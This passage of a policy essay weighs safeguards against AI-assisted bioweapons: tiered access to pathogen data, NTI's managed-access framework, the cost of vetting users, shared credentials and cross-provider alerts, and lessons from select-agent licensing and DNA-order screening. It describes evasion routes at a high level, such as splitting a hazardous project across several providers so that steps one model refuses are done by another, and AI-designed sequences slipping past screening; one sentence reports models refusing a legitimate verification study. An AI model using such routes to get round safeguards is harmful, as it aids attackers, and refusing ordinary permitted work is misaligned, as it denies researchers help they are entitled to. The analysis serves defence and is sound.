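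The Board would govern only newly created data, because data that thousands of laboratories have already copied can't be recalled. This makes the plan much easier to accept but limits what it can do, especially at BDL-1, since a great deal of general information about viral sequences is already online.

The higher levels look more promising. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a US National Academies report, notes that high-quality datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour is therefore probably scarcer, and Bloomfield and colleagues think such data matters most for dangerous capabilities. If they are right, controls could still be in place before most of the worst data exists.

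But the government may soon help produce more of this data. According to Axios, the White House's Genesis Mission aims to build AI systems trained on massive scientific datasets. Rules adopted after such a project publishes its data would come too late to control that data.

Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) supports tiered access to data, but calls it an open question whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough or whether the controls would have to cover more of biology. If AI models can learn about dangerous biological traits from broader data, controls limited to human pathogens would inconvenience virologists without stopping attackers.

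Data controls also do little about general-purpose models that explain known biology. A novice who wants help with a known pathogen needs patient instruction in published methods, which a downloaded chatbot may already provide. The proposal targets models that could help design something worse than nature has produced, so it can complement controls on who uses a model but can't replace them all.

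Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia makes a similar point in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). He compares the *Science* paper with a framework by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for NTI, which would tier access to biological AI tools by each tool's risk. He treats them as complementary because the *Science* proposal would control the data that goes into a model, while the NTI framework would control who uses the finished tool.

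### Materials and the rest of RAND's strategy

An attacker with an unrestricted model and all the data would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra, the molecular biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told RAND that getting information from a model is one small step. A supplier can stop the attacker by refusing to sell them DNA, even if it doesn't know which model they used.

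Screening works only if it recognises what the customer is ordering. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening. This makes it more important to check the customer as well as the order. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) also recommends enforcing existing protections on materials and equipment, and checking records of how a sequence came about before anyone makes it.

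In August, RAND (2026) published a strategy that combines nine measures because no single one is reliable enough. Guerra and her colleagues focused on the worst cases, which she described in a RAND podcast as events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Some of the measures would also help against smaller attacks, which are outside the strategy's scope.

Three of the nine measures, including managed access and safeguards for open models, restrict dangerous information and AI tools. A fourth expands product and customer screening for materials used in biological weapons. Two more detect misuse by monitoring AI use in real time and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments. The last three are early warning of an outbreak, attribution (working out who caused it) and rapid response. RAND treats these as deterrents because attackers may give up if they expect to be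 caught or expect the outbreak to die out.

In this plan, managed access is most useful against people with few resources. A lone attacker may give up if he can't get the information or materials he needs. RAND expects well-funded groups and states to find ways around such barriers, and hopes to deter them by raising the cost of an attack or the chance of discovery. But fear of discovery won't deter someone who wants credit for an attack or doesn't expect to survive it.

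Sharing information helps because a single company may see nothing alarming. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reprints RAND's example of an attacker who tries several models, approaches several DNA suppliers and buys materials from separate vendors. Each company sees an ambiguous customer, and only someone who combines their records can see the pattern. This is an argument for a shared institution, even if each company still controls access to its own products.

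Layers of safeguards work best when they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each stopped half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight would get past them all. But the layers aren't fully independent, since a scientist with a respectable employer could pass the checks at an AI company, a data platform and a DNA supplier for the same reason. Combining measures therefore protects the public less against insiders than this calculation suggests.

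RAND also cautions that some of the measures will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. The data proposal shares the second weakness, because a laboratory abroad could publish data that an American laboratory had to protect.

### The case for keeping data open

Supporters of open science object first that restrictions would harm research. Other laboratories need the data behind a finding to check it, and scientists may use a dataset for something its creators never considered. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from an engineering-biology research group, argues for proportionate controls on biological AI tools because of their promise for vaccines, farming, new materials and personalised medicine. A badly drawn rule could slow this work to prevent an attack that might never happen.

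The data proposal would leave nearly all data open, on the grounds that open data makes research faster and easier to reproduce. A second team could still check a finding based on restricted data by rerunning the first team's program inside a trusted research environment, and some of these environments keep a public log of every job. The second team would need approval, though, and a critic of the finding shouldn't have to get it from the team that published it.

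Turner raises a more urgent problem in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). He admires the proposal but wonders how it would have worked early in that outbreak, when scientists everywhere needed data on a new human virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak. But officials may not know for weeks whether a cluster of illnesses is significant, and sharing data helps most during those weeks. A safer rule would release data on a newly found natural pathogen by default and make officials justify any restriction.

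Poorer countries have particular reason to worry about access. A laboratory in Kampala might collect samples during a local outbreak, send them abroad for analysis and then have to apply to an American platform to study the results. It might also struggle to pay user fees or pass identity checks designed for American universities. The companion paper recommends that Congress make compliance affordable for small laboratories, but it doesn't explain how laboratories abroad would get access. A fair system would at least guarantee access for the institutions that supplied the samples and have hosts in more than one country.

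Guerra thinks the trade-off is manageable. She told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that she wanted large new collections of biological data to help cure diseases, with tiered access that reserves the riskiest parts for legitimate scientists. Jon Judd, a policy fellow at EBRC, sees managed access as a way to make data more useful. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes American biological data as highly siloed and hard to combine. Open data isn't much help in a format nobody else can use, so a well-run platform might give some researchers more usable data than they have now.

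The other objection is that restrictions would concentrate power. Guerra points out that much of the data at drug and biotechnology companies is already proprietary. If universities could no longer publish certain data, a company with its own laboratories could still train models on the data it produced, while smaller competitors would lose a free source. Applying the rules to companies would make them protect their data, but they would still own it.

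A similar dispute surrounds open models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies acknowledged the risks but argued that open models help more people defend themselves and find and fix flaws. Days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Both sides have a financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

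*Beyond the Binary* (2026) credits open-weight models with enabling research and widening access, but notes that nobody can recall them after release. Data controls may suit supporters of open models better than a ban. If the most hazardous data stayed protected, Bloomfield and colleagues argue, developers could release models openly with less worry about what others might train them to do. A university might then have to protect one dataset but be free to publish a model it hadn't trained on that data.

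### What would settle the dispute

The central disagreement is about how much dangerous capability comes from the data that the Board would restrict, and researchers could measure this. They could train several versions of a biological AI tool that differed only in their training data, adding one Biosecurity Data Level at a time. They would then test each version on the same hazardous tasks and the same useful ones, such as predicting which vaccine designs will work.

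A large gap on the hazardous tasks and a small one on the useful tasks would make a strong case for restricting that level. If the gaps were similar, the Board would be giving up medical progress for safety and would need to argue openly that this was worthwhile. If the copies trained only on general viral data did nearly as well at everything, the plan would be seriously undermined, because much of that data is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses thrive, and that they would have to revise their framework if such models generalise well enough.

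The researchers would also have to test whether the gap lasts. A separate team could try to restore the missing capability using only public data, and record how much time and money it needed. The team should also have access to AI agents, because the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent combined with a biological tool may have abilities that tests of either one alone would miss. The restriction would gain far more time than the four-month lag between closed and open models if recovery took a well-funded team two years, but almost none if a student could do it in a weekend.

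These experiments would produce some of the models that the controls are supposed to prevent. The researchers would have to run the experiments in a secure environment and publish the size of the gap without the models or the methods. Critics would need a trusted outsider to confirm the results.

The Board could also measure how much its draft rules would delay research. It could apply them to the data requests that scientists made in the first weeks of COVID-19 and count how many days each request would have waited.

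## Whether users can be verified at scale, and what shared infrastructure would need

Whoever controls access to models or pathogen data has to find out who the users are and what they plan to do. DNA suppliers and some pathogen databases already check where their users work. But according to *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how AI models handle hazardous biology questions, nobody has systematically deployed such checks for AI biosecurity. The paper lists these obstacles: users can share logins or fake their details, institutions vary in how they supervise staff, and knowing who someone is doesn't establish what they intend.

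### NTI's managed-access framework

In January 2026 NTI published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a plan for checking users that sorts the tools into four risk levels. The checks on a user depend on the tool's level and on whether the user wants to download the tool or only send requests to a hosted copy. Requirements are lighter for hosted users because the host can still monitor and control the model.

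| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of many kinds of protein or genome, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one virus common in gene therapy and probably wouldn't work for others | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
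| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

A user counts as identifiable and legitimate if they have a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. If users also need a reason for access, the operator might call them or look at government identification, and check that they belong to the scientific community. To verify a specific project, the operator looks at funding documents or the institution's support, and may contact a colleague who knows the plans. DNA suppliers often also ask for a biosafety officer's signature for their riskiest orders. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks because the tools supply only information, though they note that tools connected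 to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

Developers would mostly rate their own tools, but few have access to the experts on weapons programmes that a full risk assessment needs. The framework therefore lists ways eight kinds of tool could be misused, and three features that may justify a higher level: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms. Developers still have to use judgement, and because the example at level 2 is itself a highly general model, two careful developers could rate the same tool differently.

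Carter and Butchello based the framework on 21 interviews and a virtual workshop in September 2025. Six of the interviews were with people who had set up or considered managed access. Those at smaller organisations worried about legal fees, hosting costs and staff time, while the national laboratories already had the computers, lawyers and vetting staff they needed. The interviews are good evidence of what operators find difficult, but they can't show how often the checks would stop an impostor. All the named participants work for organisations based in the United States or Europe, and none works for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

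Under the framework, funders would provide cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly, pay for new hosting platforms where none exist, and support shared resources such as template licences and software for judging users' legitimacy. Developers would consider a tool's risk during development, apply the matching controls, and record what they learn. Governments would be involved mainly at a later stage, when they and other funders would create incentives for wider adoption. In slides for the National Academies workshop *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), NTI had argued more directly that government should fund the platforms, and had named two US science agencies that could do it.

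Even at level 4, people need a reason to use a hosted copy, but not a specific project. If developers applied the same rule to general-purpose models, a vetted virologist could use the most hazardous capabilities without anyone approving her plan.

### What a very good check would find

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 10 of them intend harm. A check that catches 99% of malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag about 1,000 honest people and, on average, almost all of the 10 malicious ones. Only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

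The check still helps a lot, because a flagged applicant has about a 1 in 100 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 10,000 for an applicant chosen at random. But refusing everyone it flagged would shut out 1,000 honest scientists to stop 10 malicious people. A flag should therefore lead to an inquiry rather than an automatic refusal, and someone has to carry out about 1,000 of these inquiries.

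Project review is one way to do this. If a biologist spent two hours on each flagged application, the work would take about 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time job. Reviewing all 100,000 applications would take more than 100 biologists. If the reviewer were as accurate as the first check, she would reject about 10 malicious applicants and 10 honest ones, so half of her rejections would be right.

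That improvement depends on her using new information. If she only looks at the same CV and university email address, she will probably repeat the first check's mistakes. She needs to ask whether the plan makes scientific sense, whether it needs the restricted capability, and whether anyone else at the laboratory knows about it.

Suppose vouching by institutions deters nine of the ten malicious people from applying. The check still flags about 1,000 honest people, so now only about one flag in 1,000 is right. The public is much safer, but reviewers will find even fewer real cases and may start to approve everything. An operator that judged the system by how often its flags were right would conclude that vouching had made things worse.

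The 99% is the least realistic number in the illustration. Malicious applicants can prepare for a check, and the most dangerous may be genuine, employed scientists. A check might catch nearly all crude impostors but hardly any insiders. Operators also couldn't learn the true rate from experience, because they would see few malicious applicants and wouldn't know about those who got through. They could hire testers to apply under false identities, but that would mostly measure how well the check catches impostors. A biologist should therefore review every project involving the most hazardous work, even when nobody has flagged the applicant.

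### What checking costs

Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of routine checks on DNA customers in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. They compared five AI models with two human experts on 41 profiles of life scientists, each paired with a simulated order for a hazardous sequence. The models and experts had to confirm each customer's employer, institution type and email domain, search sanctions lists, and look for relevant past work.

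The best model decided correctly whether to flag something 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the experts. Checking a customer by hand cost $14.04, while having the model gather the information and a person make the decision cost $1.18. At those prices, checking 100,000 applicants would cost about $1.4 million by hand or $118,000 with AI help.

These figures call for some caution because the two experts were co-authors, one of them builds screening software for a living, and the person who graded the flags could often tell which answers came from whom. More seriously, the profiles came from real researchers with publications, patents or press coverage, so the study didn't test whether either method could spot an invented identity. The study also had to leave out several models, including GPT-5, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

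The costs also exclude writing to flagged customers and checking their replies. Acelas and colleagues cite an estimate of £73 for checking the customer behind each order that sequence screening flags. At that price, following up the 1,000 or so flags in the illustration would cost about £74,000. If checks wrongly flagged around 10% of honest applicants, rather than the illustration's made-up 1%, there would be about 10,000 inquiries, costing roughly £730,000 and delaying thousands of projects. Any large AI company can afford basic checks, so accuracy matters more than the price of each check.

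### The components of a shared system

A system that serves several providers would need at least eight components. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends many of the same components for AI systems that do research, including verified users and purposes, logging, institutional review and incident reporting.

| Component | Who could build it | Who could pay | What exists already | What fails without it |
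|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity proofing | Identity-checking firms, or governments that issue digital identities | AI providers, for each check | Document checks of the kind banks use | An impostor applies under a real scientist's name |
| Institutional attestation | Universities and companies, with a shared register | Institutions for their own staff; public funds for small laboratories | Staff records and biosafety committees | People keep their access after they leave or lose their jobs |
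| Project review | Panels of biologists | AI providers; governments for public-health work | Grant reviews and biosafety reviews of laboratory work | A real scientist gets help with a harmful project |
| Shared credential | A non-profit or standards body, working with providers | A levy on large developers | University logins that work on outside websites | Every provider repeats every check |
| Secure hosting | Developers, cloud companies or public computing centres | Developers for their own models; research funders for academic tools | Company servers and trusted research environments | Nobody can withdraw a model that users have copied |
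| Protected logs | Whoever hosts the model, with an outside body to confirm the records | The host | Proven methods from other fields | Someone can alter the records after an incident |
| Cross-provider alerts | The Frontier Model Forum or a new shared body | Participating providers | An industry agreement to share information about threats | A user whom one provider bans moves to another |
| Revocation and appeal | The shared body, with a separate appeal panel | The same levy | Each company's power to close its own accounts | Stolen credentials keep working, and honest users can't clear their names |

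Institutional attestation means that an employer confirms the applicant's job and vouches for her. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, base their whole proposal on it. A scientist would apply through her institution, and the provider would keep a list of institutions whose attestations it accepts and set stricter requirements for more capable models. The institution would also check her name against government lists of sanctioned people and organisations. If its staff repeatedly misused their access, everyone there could lose it.

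That threat gives institutions a strong reason to check carefully, but it may also make them too cautious. A university administrator gains little by vouching for an unusual project and could be blamed if it goes wrong. Feldman and colleagues expect little inconvenience because a scientist would need to request access only once. This seems optimistic, because people change jobs and projects. An attestation should expire after perhaps a year, and institutions should have to report departures within days.

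Project review also makes later monitoring possible. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, a vaccine researcher's designs resemble viral proteins and trigger a warning, but a reviewer sees that they fit her stated purpose and lets her continue. The same designs would be suspicious from someone who had said he was studying mitochondria. The host can make this comparison only if somebody recorded a specific purpose at the start.

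Secure hosting is harder for universities than for AI companies. Some of NTI's interviewees warned that a platform for academic tools would be expensive to build and maintain. If a US government laboratory ran it, some foreign scientists might be unable to take part. One interviewee thought some scientists would hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A funder could use existing commercial platforms instead. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of all kinds, already lets developers require users to register and accept a licence agreement. For the most hazardous tools, the host would need the stronger controls that Bloomfield and colleagues want for pathogen data, including multi-factor authentication.

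Protected logs use methods that engineers understand well. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that would accompany a biological design from one tool to the next. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so an entry that is later changed no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. A secure chip signs the entries, and a separate log accepts additions but no deletions.

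Berke and colleagues think the harder problems are institutional. No organisation exists to run the shared infrastructure, the work would fall more heavily on some researchers than others, and few institutions have people who could read the records and act on them. They recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology. That is sensible, because logs that nobody reads until after an attack can help investigators but can't help prevent the attack.

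### One review or six

One argument for a shared credential is that it avoids duplicate work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six AI providers each vet the same 500 institutions, for a total of 3,000 reviews. A shared body would need only 500 reviews and six connections, one to each provider. A seventh provider would have to carry out another 500 reviews if it vetted the institutions itself, but would need only one connection if it used the shared body.

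Each institution would answer one questionnaire instead of six. The shared body could use some of the staff time saved to check more carefully. If it used all of the time needed for 3,000 reviews, it could spend six times as long on each institution. But the savings disappear if providers don't trust the result. If all six repeated the reviews, there would be 3,500 in total, made up of 500 shared reviews and 3,000 repeats.

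The credential would be a digitally signed record of who the scientist is, where she works, what kind of project she is approved for, and when the approval expires. A provider could check the signature without calling her university. Parts of this already exist. Many researchers can log in to outside services with their university account through eduGAIN, a network that links university login systems in different countries. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, a standards body, has a "passport" format that carries a researcher's permissions from one genetic database to another. These systems can confirm a job or a permission, but they weren't designed for deciding whether someone should get help with dangerous virology.

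A shared review can also protect better than separate reviews against an attacker who needs only one model, but worse against one who needs several. Suppose a fake research institute has a 1% chance of passing any one review. If it applies to six providers separately and their mistakes are unrelated, it has an almost 6% chance of getting into at least one. With a shared review, its chance falls to 1%, but passing gives it access to all six. The average number of providers it gets into is the same either way.

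In practice the mistakes would be related, because forged papers that fool one provider would probably fool others. This reduces the shared system's advantage against the first kind of attacker, but it also makes separate reviews less effective against the second.

Shared verification can also harm honest institutions. If the shared body wrongly refuses 1% of 500 honest institutions, five lose access to all six providers. If each provider reviewed them separately with the same error rate, there would be about 30 wrong refusals, but hardly any institution would be refused by all six. A shared system therefore needs a much better appeal process than a single company does.

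### One project split across several companies

An attacker might need several models to hide what he is doing. He could ask one company's model to summarise published research, use a biological tool on another company's computers for a design step, and take the results to a third company for analysis. Each request could come from an ordinary research project, so no single company has a reason to act. The same is true in RAND's example of an attacker who spreads his purchases.

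Research is often easy to divide into separate tasks. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, split a hazardous protein-design project into eight steps that AI models could attempt separately. Seven of the 15 models they tested refused every task, while the others attempted at least some. A user refused by one company's model may therefore be able to complete that step with another company's.

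AI agents that can operate biological tools make it easier to combine the pieces. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that AI systems may increasingly approximate part of what a restricted tool does. Even a host that vetted its users perfectly could then fail to contain the capability.

DNA suppliers have a similar problem when a customer splits an order among them. The Belfer Center lists detecting split orders among the safeguards that the United States needs but doesn't require of all private suppliers.

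Alerts between companies would help. The simplest kind is a shared list of users and institutions that have lost access because of misuse, as Feldman and colleagues suggest. The list wouldn't catch a user who splits a project across companies, because no company would have seen enough to worry, so none would have banned them. To catch that user, companies would have to share weaker signals, such as a slightly odd request, and somebody would have to connect the signals that came from one person.

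The shared credential could make this possible by giving each user a code number. When a request caused mild concern, the company would report the number, the date and a broad category, but not the request itself. If three companies reported the same number within a month, a human reviewer would ask them for the details.

Users would lose a good deal of privacy. Whoever collected the reports could follow one scientist's work across every company she used. In a small field, the dates and categories alone might reveal an unpublished project, and a government could demand the records for some other purpose. Most alerts would also be wrong, for the same reason that most flags were wrong in the first illustration. Vaccine researchers would trigger more than their share of these false alerts, especially if they used several tools.

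Some limits would make the system easier to accept. It could cover only the most hazardous capabilities, delete unconfirmed reports after a few months, and bar employers and funders from seeing them. It should also tell scientists about any inquiry into them once the inquiry is over. Even with these limits, the system would miss an attacker who used a friend's account or an open-weight model for some of the steps. The loss of privacy seems justified for the few hundred or few thousand people who use the most hazardous capabilities, but hard to justify for everyone who asks a chatbot about biology.

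The industry can build on an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025. The Forum published an update on sharing AI threats and vulnerabilities in February 2026. Companies can usually describe a weakness in a model without identifying any customer. But alerts about individual scientists are much more sensitive, and companies would want legal protection before sending them.

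### Stolen and wrongly granted credentials

Someone who steals a shared credential could log in to every provider that accepts it. The shared body can reduce the damage by linking the credential to a physical key, so that a copied password isn't enough, and by making each login expire within hours. It can also limit the credential to the approved project, so that someone who stole the vaccine laboratory's credential would reach only the models and functions the laboratory needed.

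Monitoring also helps. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get, recommends monitoring how trusted researchers use restricted capabilities, partly to catch people who have stolen their credentials. A login from a new country or a sudden change of subject can reveal a thief, and the account's real owner may also notice activity they don't recognize.

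A wrongly granted credential is harder to detect than a stolen one, because the holder uses his own key from his usual workplace and no one reports a theft. He may also keep his requests close to the approved project. Colleagues might become suspicious, or a reviewer might when the approval comes up for renewal, but the providers may have no warning.

A mistaken approval could therefore go unnoticed for months, which strengthens the case for having the provider also review the most hazardous projects.

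Providers have to revoke access quickly when a login is stolen, but carefully when they suspect a user of misuse. Feldman and colleagues want a person to review every case before a provider suspends anyone, and to involve the scientist's institution where possible. This is right for a researcher whose results look odd, but someone with a stolen login could do a lot of damage before the review is finished. For apparent theft, an automatic freeze of a day or so, followed by human review, would be a better rule. Every provider would have to check the credential's status at each login, or a revoked user could continue with any provider that hadn't yet learned of the revocation.

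### Private data and trade secrets

A data breach would expose less if the identity-checking firm held only passports, the project reviewers only research plans, and the host only usage records. Reviewers would also have to sign confidentiality agreements and step aside when they work for an applicant's competitor.

Zero-retention contracts, under which the AI company deletes a customer's requests and answers as soon as it has processed them, are a more difficult problem. Drug companies have good reason to want these contracts, since nobody can steal or subpoena deleted records. But the AI company can no longer review past requests for a gradual change of purpose or help reconstruct a split project. It can do little more than block individual alarming requests as they arrive.

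A provider could refuse zero-retention contracts for its most hazardous capabilities, as Anthropic's 30-day rule for Mythos-class models in effect does, but some companies would then stay away. As a compromise, the customer could keep the full record while the host or an outside body keeps only a digital fingerprint of each entry. The customer's secrets would stay on its own computers, and it couldn't change the record later without somebody noticing.

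The customer could still destroy the record, although the fingerprints would show that something was missing. The contract would have to specify who may open the record, on what evidence and how quickly. This is probably the best arrangement for the vaccine laboratory, provided that automatic checks still run on each request and serious warnings go to someone outside the laboratory.

### Researchers without a large institution

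Startups and independent researchers have no large institution to vouch for them. Feldman and colleagues suggest that an established institution could sponsor an outside researcher and take responsibility for her, or that a private vetting firm could vouch for small companies for a fee.

University sponsorship and private vetting firms both have drawbacks. A university that sponsors a startup takes on risk for no obvious reward, and might ask for a share of the results. A vetting firm is paid by the people it approves, which gives it a reason to be lenient, so providers would have to drop firms whose clients caused trouble. Feldman and colleagues also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, which seems unfair to a researcher whose local university was merely busy or cautious.

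GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will bring more under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers into work with dangerous materials. Most of them mean no harm, but they may lack the training and equipment to prevent an accident. A sponsor could help by supervising the laboratory work as well as confirming who the researcher is.

These researchers would get access more easily under NTI's framework. It leaves hosted tools at the two lowest levels open to everyone, and at level 3 it accepts membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of the user's affiliation. Several of NTI's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, as did the participants at CEPI's Nairobi workshop. One interviewee wanted a person to make the decision, because an automatic check could easily reject a genuine laboratory with an unfamiliar name and a free email account.

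Small laboratories still need someone to vouch for them to get access to hazardous capabilities. A public vetting office could do this for free, using reviewers in several regions who know the local institutions. If it checked 5,000 small laboratories a year (an invented number) and each check cost as much as following up a flagged DNA order, the office would cost about £365,000 a year. An AI project would probably take longer to review than a DNA order, but even if each check cost ten times as much, the total would be less than £4 million a year.

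## What earlier biological controls show

The United States has tried to control dangerous biology in ways that resemble the main proposals for AI. The government licenses people to hold the most dangerous pathogens, and this scheme has lasted, though it seems to make research more expensive. DNA suppliers check their own customers, but it took 17 years for these checks to be backed by federal rules with penalties, and the rules still don't cover everyone. In 2012 officials tried to set up a system for sharing the methods of two influenza papers only with scientists who needed them, but they gave up within months.

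| | Who set the rules | Who did the checking | Who paid | Who was liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen licensing | Congress and two federal departments | The FBI, federal inspectors and the institutions | Institutions for compliance; taxpayers for inspections and FBI checks | Institutions and people who broke the rules |
| DNA suppliers' checks | An industry group, then federal agencies | The suppliers | Suppliers and their customers, with free software from non-profits | Suppliers that broke pathogen or export law; under the 2026 policy, also grant holders who buy from uncertified suppliers |
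| The influenza papers | An advisory board gave advice and the journals decided | Nobody, because the system never opened | Nobody | Nobody |

### Licensing people to hold pathogens

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin whose possession and use US law restricts to registered institutions and cleared people. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* traces the rules to 1996, when Congress worried about how easily people could obtain disease-causing agents. Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to list the dangerous ones and control their transfer. The rules largely didn't cover a laboratory that kept anthrax but never shipped any. In autumn 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and 22 people fell ill and five of them died. Congress then restricted who could have access to listed agents,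 and in 2002 it extended the rules to possession and use.

The health and agriculture departments now run the Federal Select Agent Program together. They decide which agents are on the list and inspect the laboratories. An institution that wants to work with a select agent must register, state where it will keep the agent and who will use it, and name a responsible official with the authority to enforce the rules on site. The FBI then checks each person for specific legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or a link to terrorism, and repeats the check every few years. Anyone the government refuses can ask for a review.

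This division of work is sensible because the FBI doesn't have to judge the science and the university doesn't need to see intelligence files. The responsible official is also a useful idea for AI access, because inspectors know whom to call and the university can't claim that compliance was somebody else's job. But only a few hundred institutions are registered, which is one reason the government can inspect them all. A scheme of that size could cover the most hazardous AI capabilities but not everyday virology.

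*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) counts papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws to estimate how the rules affected research. It estimates that the cost of select agent research rose roughly two- to fivefold, measured by papers per million dollars of US funding. According to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, anthrax research fell from 17 papers per million dollars to three, so the cost per paper rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000. Ebola research fell from 14 papers per million dollars to six, while the figure for *Klebsiella*, a bacterium used for comparison, stayed the same.

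The rules may not explain the whole rise. The government also put far more money into biodefence after 2001, and a field that grows suddenly has to build laboratories and train people before it publishes much. The *Klebsiella* comparison would rule out this explanation only if funding for that bacterium had grown as fast. The total number of papers and the number of researchers both went up, so scientists didn't abandon the field.

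Even so, some of the extra cost surely came from the rules. Discover's *Study* reports that Elizabeth Casman, one of the researchers, blamed it on the paperwork for transporting, guarding and using the agents. Controls on AI access could avoid some of this paperwork, because a host's computers record each request automatically, whereas someone has to log each vial by hand.

*Pathogen Security* recounts an argument by the scientists Casadevall and Relman that such rules could leave society more vulnerable by hindering work on countermeasures. The cost figures make this plausible but can't prove it, because nobody knows which vaccines or treatments the missing papers would have led to.

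### An insider and a mislabelled shipment

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters alone. If it is right, the letters came from inside the kind of institution that the programme now trusts. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

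The letters predate the FBI assessments, so they aren't strictly a failure of the present programme. But Ivins kept his access for several years after the assessments began. He had the job, the training and a good reason to handle anthrax, and he had no past convictions for a search to find. A panel of behavioural experts later identified a psychiatric history that would have barred him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it. An AI company that checked his employer and publications would have approved him.

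The other well-known failure was an accident. In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had shipped as dead. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that the Defense Department had shipped live anthrax for years to laboratories in several states and other countries. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. The Pentagon's review found that its laboratories shared no validated standard for killing the spores and confirming that they were dead.

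*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* reports that the Defense Department's security rules were stricter than the national ones. The stricter rules didn't help, because Dugway stopped treating the parcels as select agents once it had declared the spores dead. An AI developer that wrongly rated a model as low-risk would make a similar mistake, since the checks on users depend on that rating. Independent testing of the rating may therefore prevent more harm than another check on users.

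The US select agent programme punishes rule-breakers with fines and prison sentences. Texas A&M University agreed to pay $1 million in 2008 after it failed to report a laboratory worker's infection promptly. But the rules don't compensate victims. The widow of the first person to die in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks had to sue the government, which settled for $2.5 million ten years after his death.

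### How DNA suppliers came to screen their customers

DNA suppliers began checking orders before any government told them to. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a fragment of smallpox DNA, designed to be as harmless as possible, and had it sent to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes how seven suppliers, who wanted sensible regulation in place before anything bad happened, formed a group that summer to harmonise their checks. The group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

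By 2009 suppliers disagreed about how carefully to screen orders. An association of German companies wanted human experts to examine suspicious orders. Two of the largest suppliers proposed comparing orders automatically with a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which they would keep updating. This was faster and cheaper than human review but less thorough. Critics objected, and the two companies withdrew the plan within months. In November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol was similar to the German association's. Members would screen every order, have an expert review possible matches, check customers, keep records for eight years, and refuse or report suspicious orders.

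The IGSC's customer screening is a know-your-customer check, which requires a supplier to establish who a customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. Hopkins (2026) explains in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the companies wanted a common standard partly to stop buyers from trying one supplier after another until one sold to them without screening. AI companies have the same problem because each sets its own access rules.

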